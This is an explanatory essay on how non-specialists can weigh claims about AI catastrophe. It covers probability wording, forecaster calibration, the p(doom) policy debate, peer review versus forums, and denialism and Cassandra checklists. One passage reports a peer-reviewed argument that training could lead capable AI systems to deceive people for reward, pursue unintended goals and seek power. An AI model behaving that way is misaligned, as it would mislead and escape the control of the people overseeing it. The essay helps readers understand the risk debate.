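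Suppose one person gave AI catastrophe a 10% chance by 2030 and another gave it none. If 2030 passes safely, the odds favoring the first person's forecast over the second's are multiplied by 0.90, a small change. If the first person had given it a 99% chance, the odds would be multiplied by 0.01. Safe years therefore count heavily only against people who gave catastrophe a high probability by a near date.

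## Stated probabilities and expressed confidence

A reader can use the absence of an AI catastrophe by 2030 to compare two people's forecasts only if both gave a probability and a date. If one had said "a serious risk" and the other "unlikely", both could claim in 2030 to have been right.

### What a number adds to words

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but their written report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses this story to show the harm vague wording can do.

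People still disagree widely about what phrases like "very likely" mean. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant by such phrases. On average, readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by only 32%. Printing the official numbers in brackets after the phrase raised the overlap to 66%, while a link to a table of definitions helped little. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports a quiz of more than 5,000 people, who disagreed most over "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40 to 50% chance.

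Words for small chances can hide agreement about the size of the risk from AI. In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of respondents put "almost no chance" between 1% and 5%. The median expert in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance. A skeptic who sees "almost no chance" of catastrophe and an expert alarmed by 3% may therefore agree about the risk and disagree only about whether 3% is alarming.

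Friedman and colleagues measured how much information forecasts lose when they are put into words. They took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and rounded each one to the middle of the band that a verbal expression would cover. "We judge that", for example, means only that something is more likely than not, so it divides probabilities into two bands. The table shows how much this rounding raised the average Brier score, where lower is better.

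| Wording | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We judge that" (two bands) | 31% worse | 15% worse | 562% worse |
| Low, moderate or high confidence (three bands) | 12% worse | 6% worse | 236% worse |
| Seven official phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain" | 0.7% worse | 0.5% worse | 6% worse |

Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy the most because their forecasts were the most accurate to begin with. Someone who gives an event a 2% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0004 if it doesn't happen, where lower is better. Rounding that forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625.

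Using seven phrases instead of numbers loses little on average, but it can lose a lot for the low probabilities that some people give for AI catastrophe. If the seven bands are equally wide, the lowest runs from 0 to 14%, which would include Hinton's lower figure of 10%, the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. A government might reasonably respond to these in very different ways. But the forecasters in this study made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the results don't show that anyone can tell a 3% risk from a 0.4% risk over the rest of the century.

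### Why the figures don't line up

Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% and Scott Alexander's estimate of 25 to 30% are for different outcomes. Amodei's is for a catastrophic outcome, and Alexander's is for AI killing everyone, which is only one kind of catastrophe. Alexander's estimate for the broader outcome should be at least as high as his estimate for extinction, so the two men probably disagree by more than the gap between these figures.

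The opposite also happens. Suppose two researchers agree on all of the following:

- there is an 80% chance that someone will build AI more capable than people by 2100;
- if someone does, there is an even chance that governments will have slowed development down first;
- the chance that people then permanently lose control by 2100 is 10% with a slowdown and 40% without one;
- half of these losses of control would lead to extinction by 2100.

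They can still give very different figures, depending on the question they think they are answering.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will people lose control if someone builds such AI with no slowdown? | Given | 40% |
| Will people lose control if someone builds it? | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% | 25% |
| Will people lose control by 2100? | 0.8 × 25% | 20% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.5 × 20% | 10% |
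| Will AI cause extinction by 2040, if a quarter of that risk falls before then? | 0.25 × 10% | 2.5% |

If one researcher answers the first question and another answers the last, a newspaper could present them as a proponent and a skeptic. Before comparing two figures, readers should find out what outcome each speaker meant, by what date, and how each assumed society would respond.

When people state a probability of AI catastrophe, the assumption they most often leave out is how society will respond. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If governments were sure to divert it, the risk of extinction would be close to zero, but they would still need to divert it. Similarly, someone who warns of AI catastrophe may give a low probability because they expect people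 to heed the warnings.

A speaker can give a useful probability by naming a specific condition, such as no new regulation before 2030. The commenter thinks "if nobody did anything" has no clear meaning for AI, because companies make their systems controllable in the normal course of making good products, but goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

One person can give two honest answers to the same question. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the argument for catastrophe fails, leaving a risk of 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it succeeds, making the risk 50%. Her average is about 5%, but she can also truthfully say that the risk is most likely 0.1%. The 5% figure is the right one for deciding on precautions, because it includes the case in which the argument succeeds. Bates faced a similar choice in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. The essay's best estimate of the risk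 from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, but Bates prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, arguing that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people may assign probabilities to unique events. They object to governments relying on such probabilities for AI catastrophe, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept. They consider three ways a forecaster might provide that justification.

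The first is past frequency, which insurers use to estimate the risk of a car accident. AI catastrophe has no comparable past events. The extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, they say, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The second is a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

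That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at roughly zero. Narayanan and Kapoor say that these estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, even after months of discussion.

They also argue that track records can't show whose judgment to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true figure. The other does the same but never reports less than 1%, so she greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, where her exaggeration adds an average of 0.00003 to her Brier score, or 0.0000003 averaged over all events. Luck affects scores far more than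 this, so it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably who was better.

That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about ordinary events. Exaggeration is much easier to catch in a collection of rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and those probabilities are right, about three of the events should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. But a good record on rare events such as coups or bank failures wouldn't show that the forecaster was right about AI. This is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, and it agrees with the 2022 tournament, where short-run accuracy was not associated with any particular view of long-run risk.

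Narayanan and Kapoor add that numbers can mislead the people who use them. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

The Doom Debates podcast's *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) replied that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay misunderstands the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and needs no list of past cases. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they aren't disputing this, since their complaint is about justifying policy to the public. Friedman and colleagues provide a better reply. Foreign policy analysts had long made a similar objection, that world politics is too complex for precise probabilities, but when ordinary forecasters gave numbers, the numbers contained real information.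 The weakness of this reply is that the forecasts had a horizon of only 76 days.

The most effective reply came from Aryeh Englander in a comment on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's blog. He pointed out that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. The essay says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a claim about probability. Englander also asked whether the policies it recommends, which would help even if the risk is negligible, should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. A government that refuses to spend $1 million on a precaution that would prevent a $1 billion loss is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 0.1%.

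Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the essay that anyone who did trust the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts', but the experts later proved more accurate on the tournament's four AI questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor said that forecasting AI milestones was worthwhile and that success at it was evidence of skill. In 2026 much of the argument has shifted to such milestones, including the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027. But people still give p(doom) figures, as Alexander did this autumn. On the other side, readers would learn much more from Narayanan's July caveat about recursive self-improvement if it came with a probability.

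### Are confident speakers more often right?

Confidence is informative when people have been trained and scored. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by Good Judgment Project volunteers, who were 65.4% sure of their answers on average and right 63.3% of the time. But forecasts they were completely sure of came true 84% of the time, less often than those made with 95% confidence, which came true 90% of the time. Their self-rated expertise on a question was not strongly related to their accuracy.

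Professional economists did much worse. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% sure, they were right two-thirds of the time. The New York Fed (2024) found that professional forecasters judge their own uncertainty fairly well up to a year ahead but poorly beyond that. Most claims about AI catastrophe look much further ahead than a year, and the people who make them get no feedback on them.

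Audiences tend to believe confident people until they see those people make a mistake. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs and gave each participant advice from a fictional adviser. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% sure and others about 30%, and the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice independently of the adviser's confidence. When participants learned after each guess how accurate the adviser had been, they followed the accurate advisers, confident or not. They gave the lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong.

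Without that feedback, an adviser's accuracy made no difference. Participants moved their estimates 93% of the way to a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way to an unconfident one's. They were also less likely to check a confident adviser. When they had to pay for feedback, 35% of those with a confident adviser bought it at least once, against 53% of those with an unconfident one.

An error on one subject can reduce people's trust in what someone says about another. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with invented witnesses. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the second, in which 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident and at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong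 about what they were doing earlier that day, the participants found the unconfident one more credible.

These experiments show how people judge speakers, not how often confident speakers are right in real life. People who hear forecasts of AI catastrophe are like the participants who got no feedback. Nobody can tell them how accurate such forecasts are, so confidence will sway them too much. They can correct for this by checking how the speaker's nearer-term predictions, made with similar confidence, turned out, such as Hinton's "completely obvious" forecast about radiologists.

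### Extreme figures, refusals and wide ranges

A figure very close to 0% or 100% usually means that the speaker has left out the chance that their argument is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that this chance often matters more than the calculated risk. Suppose a skeptic's reasoning puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed. If the risk is 5% when the reasoning is flawed, the total risk is about 0.05%, 500 times the original figure. The same problem applies to a proponent who says 99.99%, as Roman Yampolskiy does. If there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and the risk in that case is 50%, the total falls to about 97.5%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 40.

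Most disasters that people predict don't happen, so a skeptic needs less evidence to put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% than someone warning of it needs to put it at 99.9%. But Yann LeCun's figure, "effectively zero", still needs an argument strong enough to rule out nearly every way he could be wrong.

Refusing to give a number is not a bad sign in itself. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, explain at length why they object to such estimates, and have said what would prove their wider view wrong. The refusal does count against a speaker who then calls the risk "negligible" or disaster "inevitable", because those words also express a probability, but in a form that nobody can score.

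A wide range can be honest. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, written by someone whose doctoral research is on this question, puts the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years at between 5% and 95%, and the chance that it would then cause a permanent catastrophe at between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives an overall risk of between 0.005% and 90%. A reader learns almost nothing about the risk from that range, but the writer also lists what would change the estimates, such as a clearly qualified expert who has carefully considered the other side's arguments. A wide range without such a list may be a way to avoid ever being wrong. Wide ranges are also easy to misquote, since one newspaper can report "up to 90%" and another "as low as 0.005%". A reader can ask the speaker for a single best guess too, the figure they would use to decide how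 much to spend on precautions.

Speakers who admit uncertainty may lose credibility. In *How Humility Can Restore Trust in Expertise* (Scientific American), two researchers report that most people think of experts mainly as people with exceptional knowledge, and few mention humility. The researchers then asked 200 managers to imagine working with a legal specialist who was open about the limits of his expertise. Managers who had first watched a short video on the value of humble experts rated him more highly than those who had watched other videos.

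## Peer review and publishing on forums

People who doubt their own conclusions can ask other experts to look for mistakes before publishing. The formal version of this is peer review, in which a journal or conference has specialists examine a piece of work and publishes it only if it passes. Most of what the public reads about AI catastrophe, whether from those who warn of it or those who dismiss it, hasn't been peer reviewed.

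### What reviewers do and what they miss

A journal usually works like this:

1. An author submits a manuscript, and an editor rejects it straight away if it is clearly weak or off topic.
2. The editor sends the remaining manuscripts to two or more specialists, who normally stay anonymous so that they can criticise freely.
3. Each specialist writes a report and recommends accepting the manuscript, rejecting it or asking for changes.
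4. The author answers the reports and revises, sometimes several times.
5. The editor decides.

Machine-learning researchers mostly publish through conferences, which run a similar review process once a year on a deadline. Senior researchers called area chairs do much of the editor's job, and many of the reviewers have submitted papers of their own.

Reviewers can spot a conclusion that goes beyond the data, a missing comparison, or earlier work the author overlooked. They rarely repeat experiments, so they can miss invented data and subtle errors.

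The evidence on how well reviewers judge papers is mixed. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) followed submissions to four economics journals and found that the papers referees liked more were later cited more. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had two separate committees judge about a tenth of its submissions. Each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers and rejected about half of those the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, each would have rejected about three-quarters of the other's choices. So the committees agreed more than chance would predict, but a rejected paper could often have got in with different reviewers.

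Reviewers did much worse with a planted mistake. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. At that rate, four independent reviewers would have about a 5% chance of catching it, since 1 − (78/79)⁴ ≈ 0.05. Even if every catch led to rejection, acceptance would multiply the odds that a paper is free of such a flaw by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Many flaws are easier to find than that one, but acceptance doesn't mean that somebody has verified the result.

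Anderson still counts evading peer review as a sign of irresponsibility, because she is judging the author's willingness to be corrected. An author who submits a paper lets people who can find its mistakes look for them and reject it. Someone who goes straight to the press chooses an audience that can't find the mistakes. For this purpose, submitting the work matters, whether or not a journal accepts it. If reviewers reject an unorthodox paper for bad reasons, the author can publish their reports and answer them.

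### Where work on AI risk appears

Much writing on AI risk first appears on LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and on the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for alignment research whose posts also appear on LessWrong. Few universities worked on the subject when these sites began, so writers had no obvious journal to submit to. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) describes a community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and sources. AI companies also publish safety research on their own websites. Researchers of all kinds post papers on arXiv, a free online archive whose moderators screen submissions but don't review them in detail.

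| Venue | Who checks the work first | Where readers can find objections |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | Editor and anonymous specialists | Later articles; the reports usually stay private |
| Machine-learning conference | Anonymous reviewers and area chairs | Some conferences publish the reviews |
| arXiv | Moderators | Other papers |
| LessWrong, Alignment Forum | Nobody, for established users | Comments under the post |
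| Company website | The company's staff, and sometimes invited outsiders | Elsewhere |
| Newsletter or social media | Nobody | Replies, which the writer can often hide |

Nobody seems to have measured what share of safety work has passed peer review. That share would be hard to define because a forum post can be a finished study or a passing thought. Existing counts are incomplete. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews only peer-reviewed research, although it calls LessWrong and the Alignment Forum "central platforms" for discussing the subject in some communities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts papers from three companies, gathered partly from their websites, but omits research they kept private or released in other forms.

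Safety researchers now have peer-reviewed venues to submit to, and the peer-reviewed part of the literature is growing quickly. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences, and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% (about 35 papers) in 2020 to 6.4% (about 1,290) in 2025. The category includes research on preventing misuse and on interpreting what happens inside models, so only some of these papers bear on catastrophe.

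Legislators and officials see a good deal of research that hasn't passed peer review. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the research that companies, campaigners and academics cited when they commented on proposed AI rules. Preprints, meaning papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles. Of 921 different preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more may follow because many were recent.

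### How forums check what they publish

On LessWrong, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from users with better standing count for more. Readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Only approved members can post directly to the Alignment Forum.

Since 2019 LessWrong has also held a yearly review. Users nominate posts that are at least a year old, write reviews of them and vote on which have held up. Journals have nothing quite like it, since they judge a paper before anyone knows whether it will hold up. But the voters are the site's own users, so the review shows which ideas held up within that community.

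Open comment can be more thorough than peer review. Few reviewers would have had time to work through the code behind *AI 2027*, as the blogger titotal did. It can also be quick. In May 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, mistakenly said that a paid review service belonged to an academic publisher. A commenter pointed this out, and the writer posted a correction the same day.

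Most posts get far less attention than this. *An Alignment Journal*, a plan by people in the field for a new journal, says that online feedback on safety research is extremely uneven and often lacks deep expert review for all but the most popular work. So a non-specialist can't tell from a high rating whether experts have examined a post or hundreds of people just enjoyed it.

### Thorstad's critique

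The philosopher David Thorstad thinks forum comments are no substitute for peer review. He mainly criticizes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. He argues that its forums aren't independent, because the people who run and read them share a cause. Anyone can comment, including people who have never studied the subject. Reviewers whose names are public have reason to be gentle with colleagues and funders. Most importantly, no commenter can block a post or insist on changes. Even when a large foundation commissions expert reviews of a report, he says, it has in effect already decided to publish.

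Much of this is right, particularly the point about the power to refuse. Thorstad's evidence that formal review works is less convincing. It consists mainly of surveys in which researchers approve of the system and studies in which reviewers' scores predict later citations. The citation studies show that reviewers can pick out work that other academics will value, but academics can also cite a mistaken paper heavily. He admits that nobody vets his blog posts and that each takes him about four hours, while a paper takes about four months. He makes his case against unreviewed writing in an unreviewed essay, so readers have to judge it on its arguments, as they would a LessWrong post.

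The first argument for forums is that they are faster than peer review. AAAI, another large AI conference, took from August to November 2025 to review the papers for its 2026 meeting. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that the length of tasks AI can do doubles in about the same time. When METR published its report in November 2026, critics challenged its interpretation within days.

Forums are also open. Anyone can read the objections beside the claim, whereas a journal's readers usually learn only that the paper passed.

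Forum users often say that academic reviewers don't know the subject. Thorstad could reply that every unorthodox group says so, but the organisers of NeurIPS partly agree. Their *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) admits that reviewers may not be qualified to judge new topics, and that even experienced ones struggle while the relevant experts are still emerging. This is a good reason not to rely on a machine-learning conference's verdict on a theory of how superhuman AI would behave. It is a weaker reason to disregard reviewers on economics, biology or political history, where proponents could ask existing experts to review their claims.

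### Conferences under strain

Formal review has deteriorated since Thorstad made his case in 2023. Submissions to the ICML conference rose from 6,538 that year to 24,661 in 2026, and those to AAAI roughly doubled in a single year. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, almost always unpaid. NeurIPS relied on more first-time area chairs in 2025, and its organisers noticed reviewers raising their scores to end an argument with the authors.

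Many reviewers now have AI write their reviews. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found that 15,899 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, or 21%, were entirely AI-written. The software flagged none of the conference's human-written reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated.

ICLR (2026) describes other problems that year. The organisers rejected papers that cited nonexistent publications. Then somebody exploited a security flaw to release the identities of authors and reviewers. After that, people reported threats, harassment and attempts at collusion, which put pressure on reviewers to change their scores. The organisers assigned new area chairs and reset the scores to what they had been before authors replied.

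Banning AI didn't keep it out of reviews for ICML 2026. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to a policy that either prohibited AI or allowed limited help with reading and polishing. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway. Software classed only 52.2% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written. Acceptance rates were still almost the same under the two policies, at 27.0% and 26.5%.

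Some AI reviews may be better than human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, for less than $1 a paper. Authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought the AI made more technical errors of its own and dwelt more on minor points. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews of 124 papers with reviews by well-paid human experts. The AI reviews scored better on every measure and made incorrect claims roughly one-third as often. A second AI model did most of the judging, though former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews.

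These results weaken the complaint that nobody has reviewed a forum post, because its writer can now get a competent AI review cheaply. Such a review doesn't replace what Anderson was looking for, since the writer can ignore its criticism without anybody knowing.

### arXiv's rule and a new journal

On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced in the notice *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer-science section would consider review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. A review article summarises existing research, and a position paper argues for a view. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month because AI had made them easy to write, and that many were little more than lists of references.

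Ordinary research papers can still go on arXiv without peer review, but many general arguments about AI catastrophe, for and against, are position papers. Reviewers should have passed any position paper that appeared in the computer-science section after that date, so readers can infer more from its presence there than they used to. People whose papers don't pass can still publish on a forum or in a newsletter.

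NeurIPS accepts position papers through a separate track, where AI-written submissions have also been a problem. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 submissions to the track, or 18.4%, for breaking a rule that people must write the papers themselves. It asked for proof that another 123 had complied.

*An Alignment Journal* describes a new journal that aims to combine the speed of forums with proper review. The journal plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. One reviewer will write a public summary of each accepted paper, including its weaknesses and caveats, and the journal will normally publish the reviewers' names. This would give non-specialists much more to judge by than the fact that a paper was accepted. The journal's sister project has already tried paid reviews and public summaries for a conference's proceedings, at about $850 a paper.

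According to *The Alignment Journal*, the editors have begun inviting papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. They want arguments "precise enough to be wrong" and welcome refutations of published results. The journal's ties to AI safety and its scope limit its use to the public. Its money comes largely from funds that support AI safety, and several of its editors and advisers work in that field, so Thorstad's worry about independence applies to it as well. Most public arguments about catastrophe would fall outside its scope, because it is unlikely to take papers on governance or the effects of AI on society and turns away position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

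### The International AI Safety Report

Governments set up another kind of expert scrutiny after a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and ways to reduce them. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. About a hundred experts contributed to the first, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, which advised the writers but left decisions about the content to them.

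The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent in this dispute to the national academy reports that Anderson recommends. The first edition reported that some experts consider losing control of AI implausible, others consider it likely, and others consider it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Readers can therefore check the report when someone on either side claims that "the experts agree". The 2025 edition also marked references from AI companies with an asterisk, which makes it easier to see which claims rely on a company's own account.

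The report has weaknesses too. Bengio is a prominent proponent, although the wide panel limits how far his view can shape the text. The writers summarise studies without replicating them, so they can pass on an error that everybody missed. Silva objects more broadly that the field whose work the report draws on defines catastrophe in a way that leaves out harms such as racism. In Silva's sample, 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Reviewers who share a field's assumptions rarely challenge them, whether they review for a conference or comment on a forum.

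### Skeptics and the marker's present worth

Skeptics bypass peer review about as often as proponents do. Steven Pinker's replies to Scott Alexander appeared outside journals, and so did Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology". A reader who marks *AI 2027* down for appearing on its writers' own website should mark these down too. A speaker's other peer-reviewed papers do not make up for the missing review, since no reviewer has approved Geoffrey Hinton's or Yann LeCun's estimate of the risk.

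Both sides have peer-reviewed arguments. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann make a case for concern in "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", which the ICLR conference accepted in 2024. They argue that current training methods could lead very capable systems to deceive people for higher rewards, acquire goals that nobody intended, and seek power to achieve those goals.

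On the skeptical side, Thorstad published "High risk, low reward" in the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 2023. *Podcast Interview with David Thorstad on Existential Risk* describes his central idea, a tension between thinking that extinction is likely and thinking that the future is astronomically valuable. A simple model shows the problem. Suppose that each century people survive is worth v and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

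v(1 − r)/r.

If each century has value v and carries the same extinction risk r, removing all of this century's risk raises the expected value of the future by exactly v, to v/r. With a 20% risk per century, the value rises from 4v to 5v. Preventing extinction now therefore adds only one century's worth of value, because the same danger returns in the next. People who fear extinction usually answer that the danger will fall sharply if people get through the present period.

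Neither paper estimates how likely AI catastrophe is. Ngo and colleagues describe a way it could happen, and Thorstad's argument concerns how much preventing extinction is worth. He argues in a series of blog posts that the probability is far lower than many effective altruists believe. When a speaker cites a peer-reviewed paper, readers should check which part of the argument the paper covers.

Peer review is therefore a weak marker of care. Suppose 40% of careful commentators and 25% of careless ones have a peer-reviewed paper behind their main claim. Finding one multiplies the odds that a commentator is careful by 1.6, and finding none multiplies them by 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. The true figures may be closer together now that reviewers are so overloaded. Active evasion is still informative, because careful people rarely do it. If 2% of careful commentators and 15% of careless ones have refused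 without good reason to share the data behind a claim, a refusal divides the odds that a commentator is careful by 7.5.

### What to check on a page

A non-specialist can look for four things on any page, whether it is a journal article, a forum post or a newsletter.

- **Named reviewers.** Many reports thank people for comments, which shows only that those people saw a draft. It is more useful if the page says what they disagreed with, or if at least one of them has publicly criticised the writer before.
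- **Visible objections.** These may be comments, published reviews or a link to a critic. An empty comment section says little, because most posts get no serious reading. Readers should look for a specific objection and see whether the writer answered it.
- **Dated corrections.** The post about paid review gave the date and the minute of its correction, named the commenter who had found the error and explained how it happened. 404 Media also corrected its report on arXiv, which had wrongly suggested that the site was refusing computer-science papers still under review. Its note explains the mistake but has no date, so people who read the article earlier can't tell which version they saw.
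- **Released data.** Titotal could find the bug in the *AI 2027* model only because its makers had published the code. A writer may have a good reason to withhold data, such as protecting people's privacy or not helping attackers, but should say what it is.

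## Checklists for denialism and alarmism

People who warn of AI catastrophe sometimes call skeptics denialists, and skeptics call them alarmists. Both terms imply that a speaker mishandles evidence, and researchers have published lists of signs to look for. A non-specialist can check for many of these signs without judging the science. But the lists come from disputes over tobacco, climate and natural disasters, where the facts were more settled than they are for AI or later became clear.

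### The denialism checklist

The Hoofnagle brothers, an American lawyer and a physiologist, defined denialism as using rhetorical arguments to make it look as if there is a legitimate debate when there isn't one. Diethelm and McKee (2009), in *Denialism*, turned the idea into a guide for public health scientists, with five elements that denialists use in some combination:

- **Conspiracy theories.** Denialists explain scientists' agreement as a secret plot, with peer review as the means of suppressing dissent.
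- **Fake experts.** These are people who claim expertise but whose views contradict established knowledge. In 1974 an executive at the tobacco company R J Reynolds devised a system for scoring scientists by how far they supported the industry. Denialists also attack the motives of the real experts.
- **Cherry-picking.** Denialists cite isolated papers against the consensus, or attack the weakest papers for it to discredit the whole field. Campaigners against vaccination went on citing a study of 12 children after 10 of its 13 authors had retracted the suggested link to autism.
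- **Impossible expectations.** In the early 1990s Philip Morris promoted a standard under which even an exposure that doubled the odds of a disease would not have counted as strong evidence of a cause.
- **Logical fallacies and misrepresentation.** Some pro-smoking groups compared tobacco control to Nazism because Hitler had supported anti-smoking campaigns.

In all of Diethelm and McKee's cases, which include HIV, smoking and evolution, a few vocal people tried to persuade the public to reject an overwhelming scientific consensus. Diethelm and McKee advise scientists to expose such people's tactics rather than debate the subject with them. So the checklist was designed for recognising bad faith when the science is settled, not for showing which side of an open question is right.

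### The Cassandra Coefficient

*Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, examines the opposite mistake, ignoring experts whose warnings turn out to be right. Clarke was a White House counter-terrorism official who had been among the most worried about al-Qaeda before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Eddy runs an intelligence firm. Their cases include experts who foresaw the flooding of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They call these experts Cassandras, after the Greek prophet whom nobody believed.

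The "Cassandra Coefficient" has four components, according to The Washington Times (2017). Users rate each one high, medium, low or absent by considering 24 factors, some of which appear in the table.

| Component | Examples of factors |
|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before; an erroneous consensus against it |
| The decision-makers | Nobody in particular is responsible; the remedy offends their ideology |
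| The person warning | Proven technical expertise; reliance on data; an off-putting personality |
| The critics | A personal or professional stake in the warning being wrong |

Clarke and Eddy want analysts to use their own judgment when applying the coefficient, which isn't a formula, according to *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (Garber, 2017). Clarke was stricter about the person warning when he spoke at MIT. He said that a Cassandra must be a recognised expert in the field, work from data, and have asked other experts to prove the warning wrong, according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*.

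Inviting disproof is a good test, but many of Clarke and Eddy's other factors explain why people ignored a warning and don't show whether it was true. For example, plenty of people with baseless theories also have off-putting personalities. Clarke and Eddy mostly studied warnings that came true, so they could not show how often false warnings have the same features. A reader needs the rates for both true and false warnings to calculate a likelihood ratio.

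Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) applied the coefficient to other cases. The coefficient would have led the reviewer to give low priority to warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, one of the book's own examples. For several other cases, including al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s and the joke about the dangers of "dihydrogen monoxide" (water), the result was "maybe".

The book presents AI as one of seven possible future catastrophes and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the person warning of it. In a 2017 article for GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy called him a "divisive figure" and asked, without answering, whether he was a modern-day Cassandra. They also reported his supporters' view that waiting to see what happens would be fatal. Clarke was more inclined to believe the warnings in *Cultivating Cassandras*, published in The Penn Gazette, where he wrote that the experts warning of the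 book's future disasters, taken together, are "very likely to be right".

The book also overstated experts' support for Yudkowsky's view. It claimed that nearly all experts expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years, and that most expected one by 2040. Bayesian Investor says fewer than half did, and suggests that Clarke and Eddy may have confused an intelligence explosion with human-level AI.

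### Signs of alarmism

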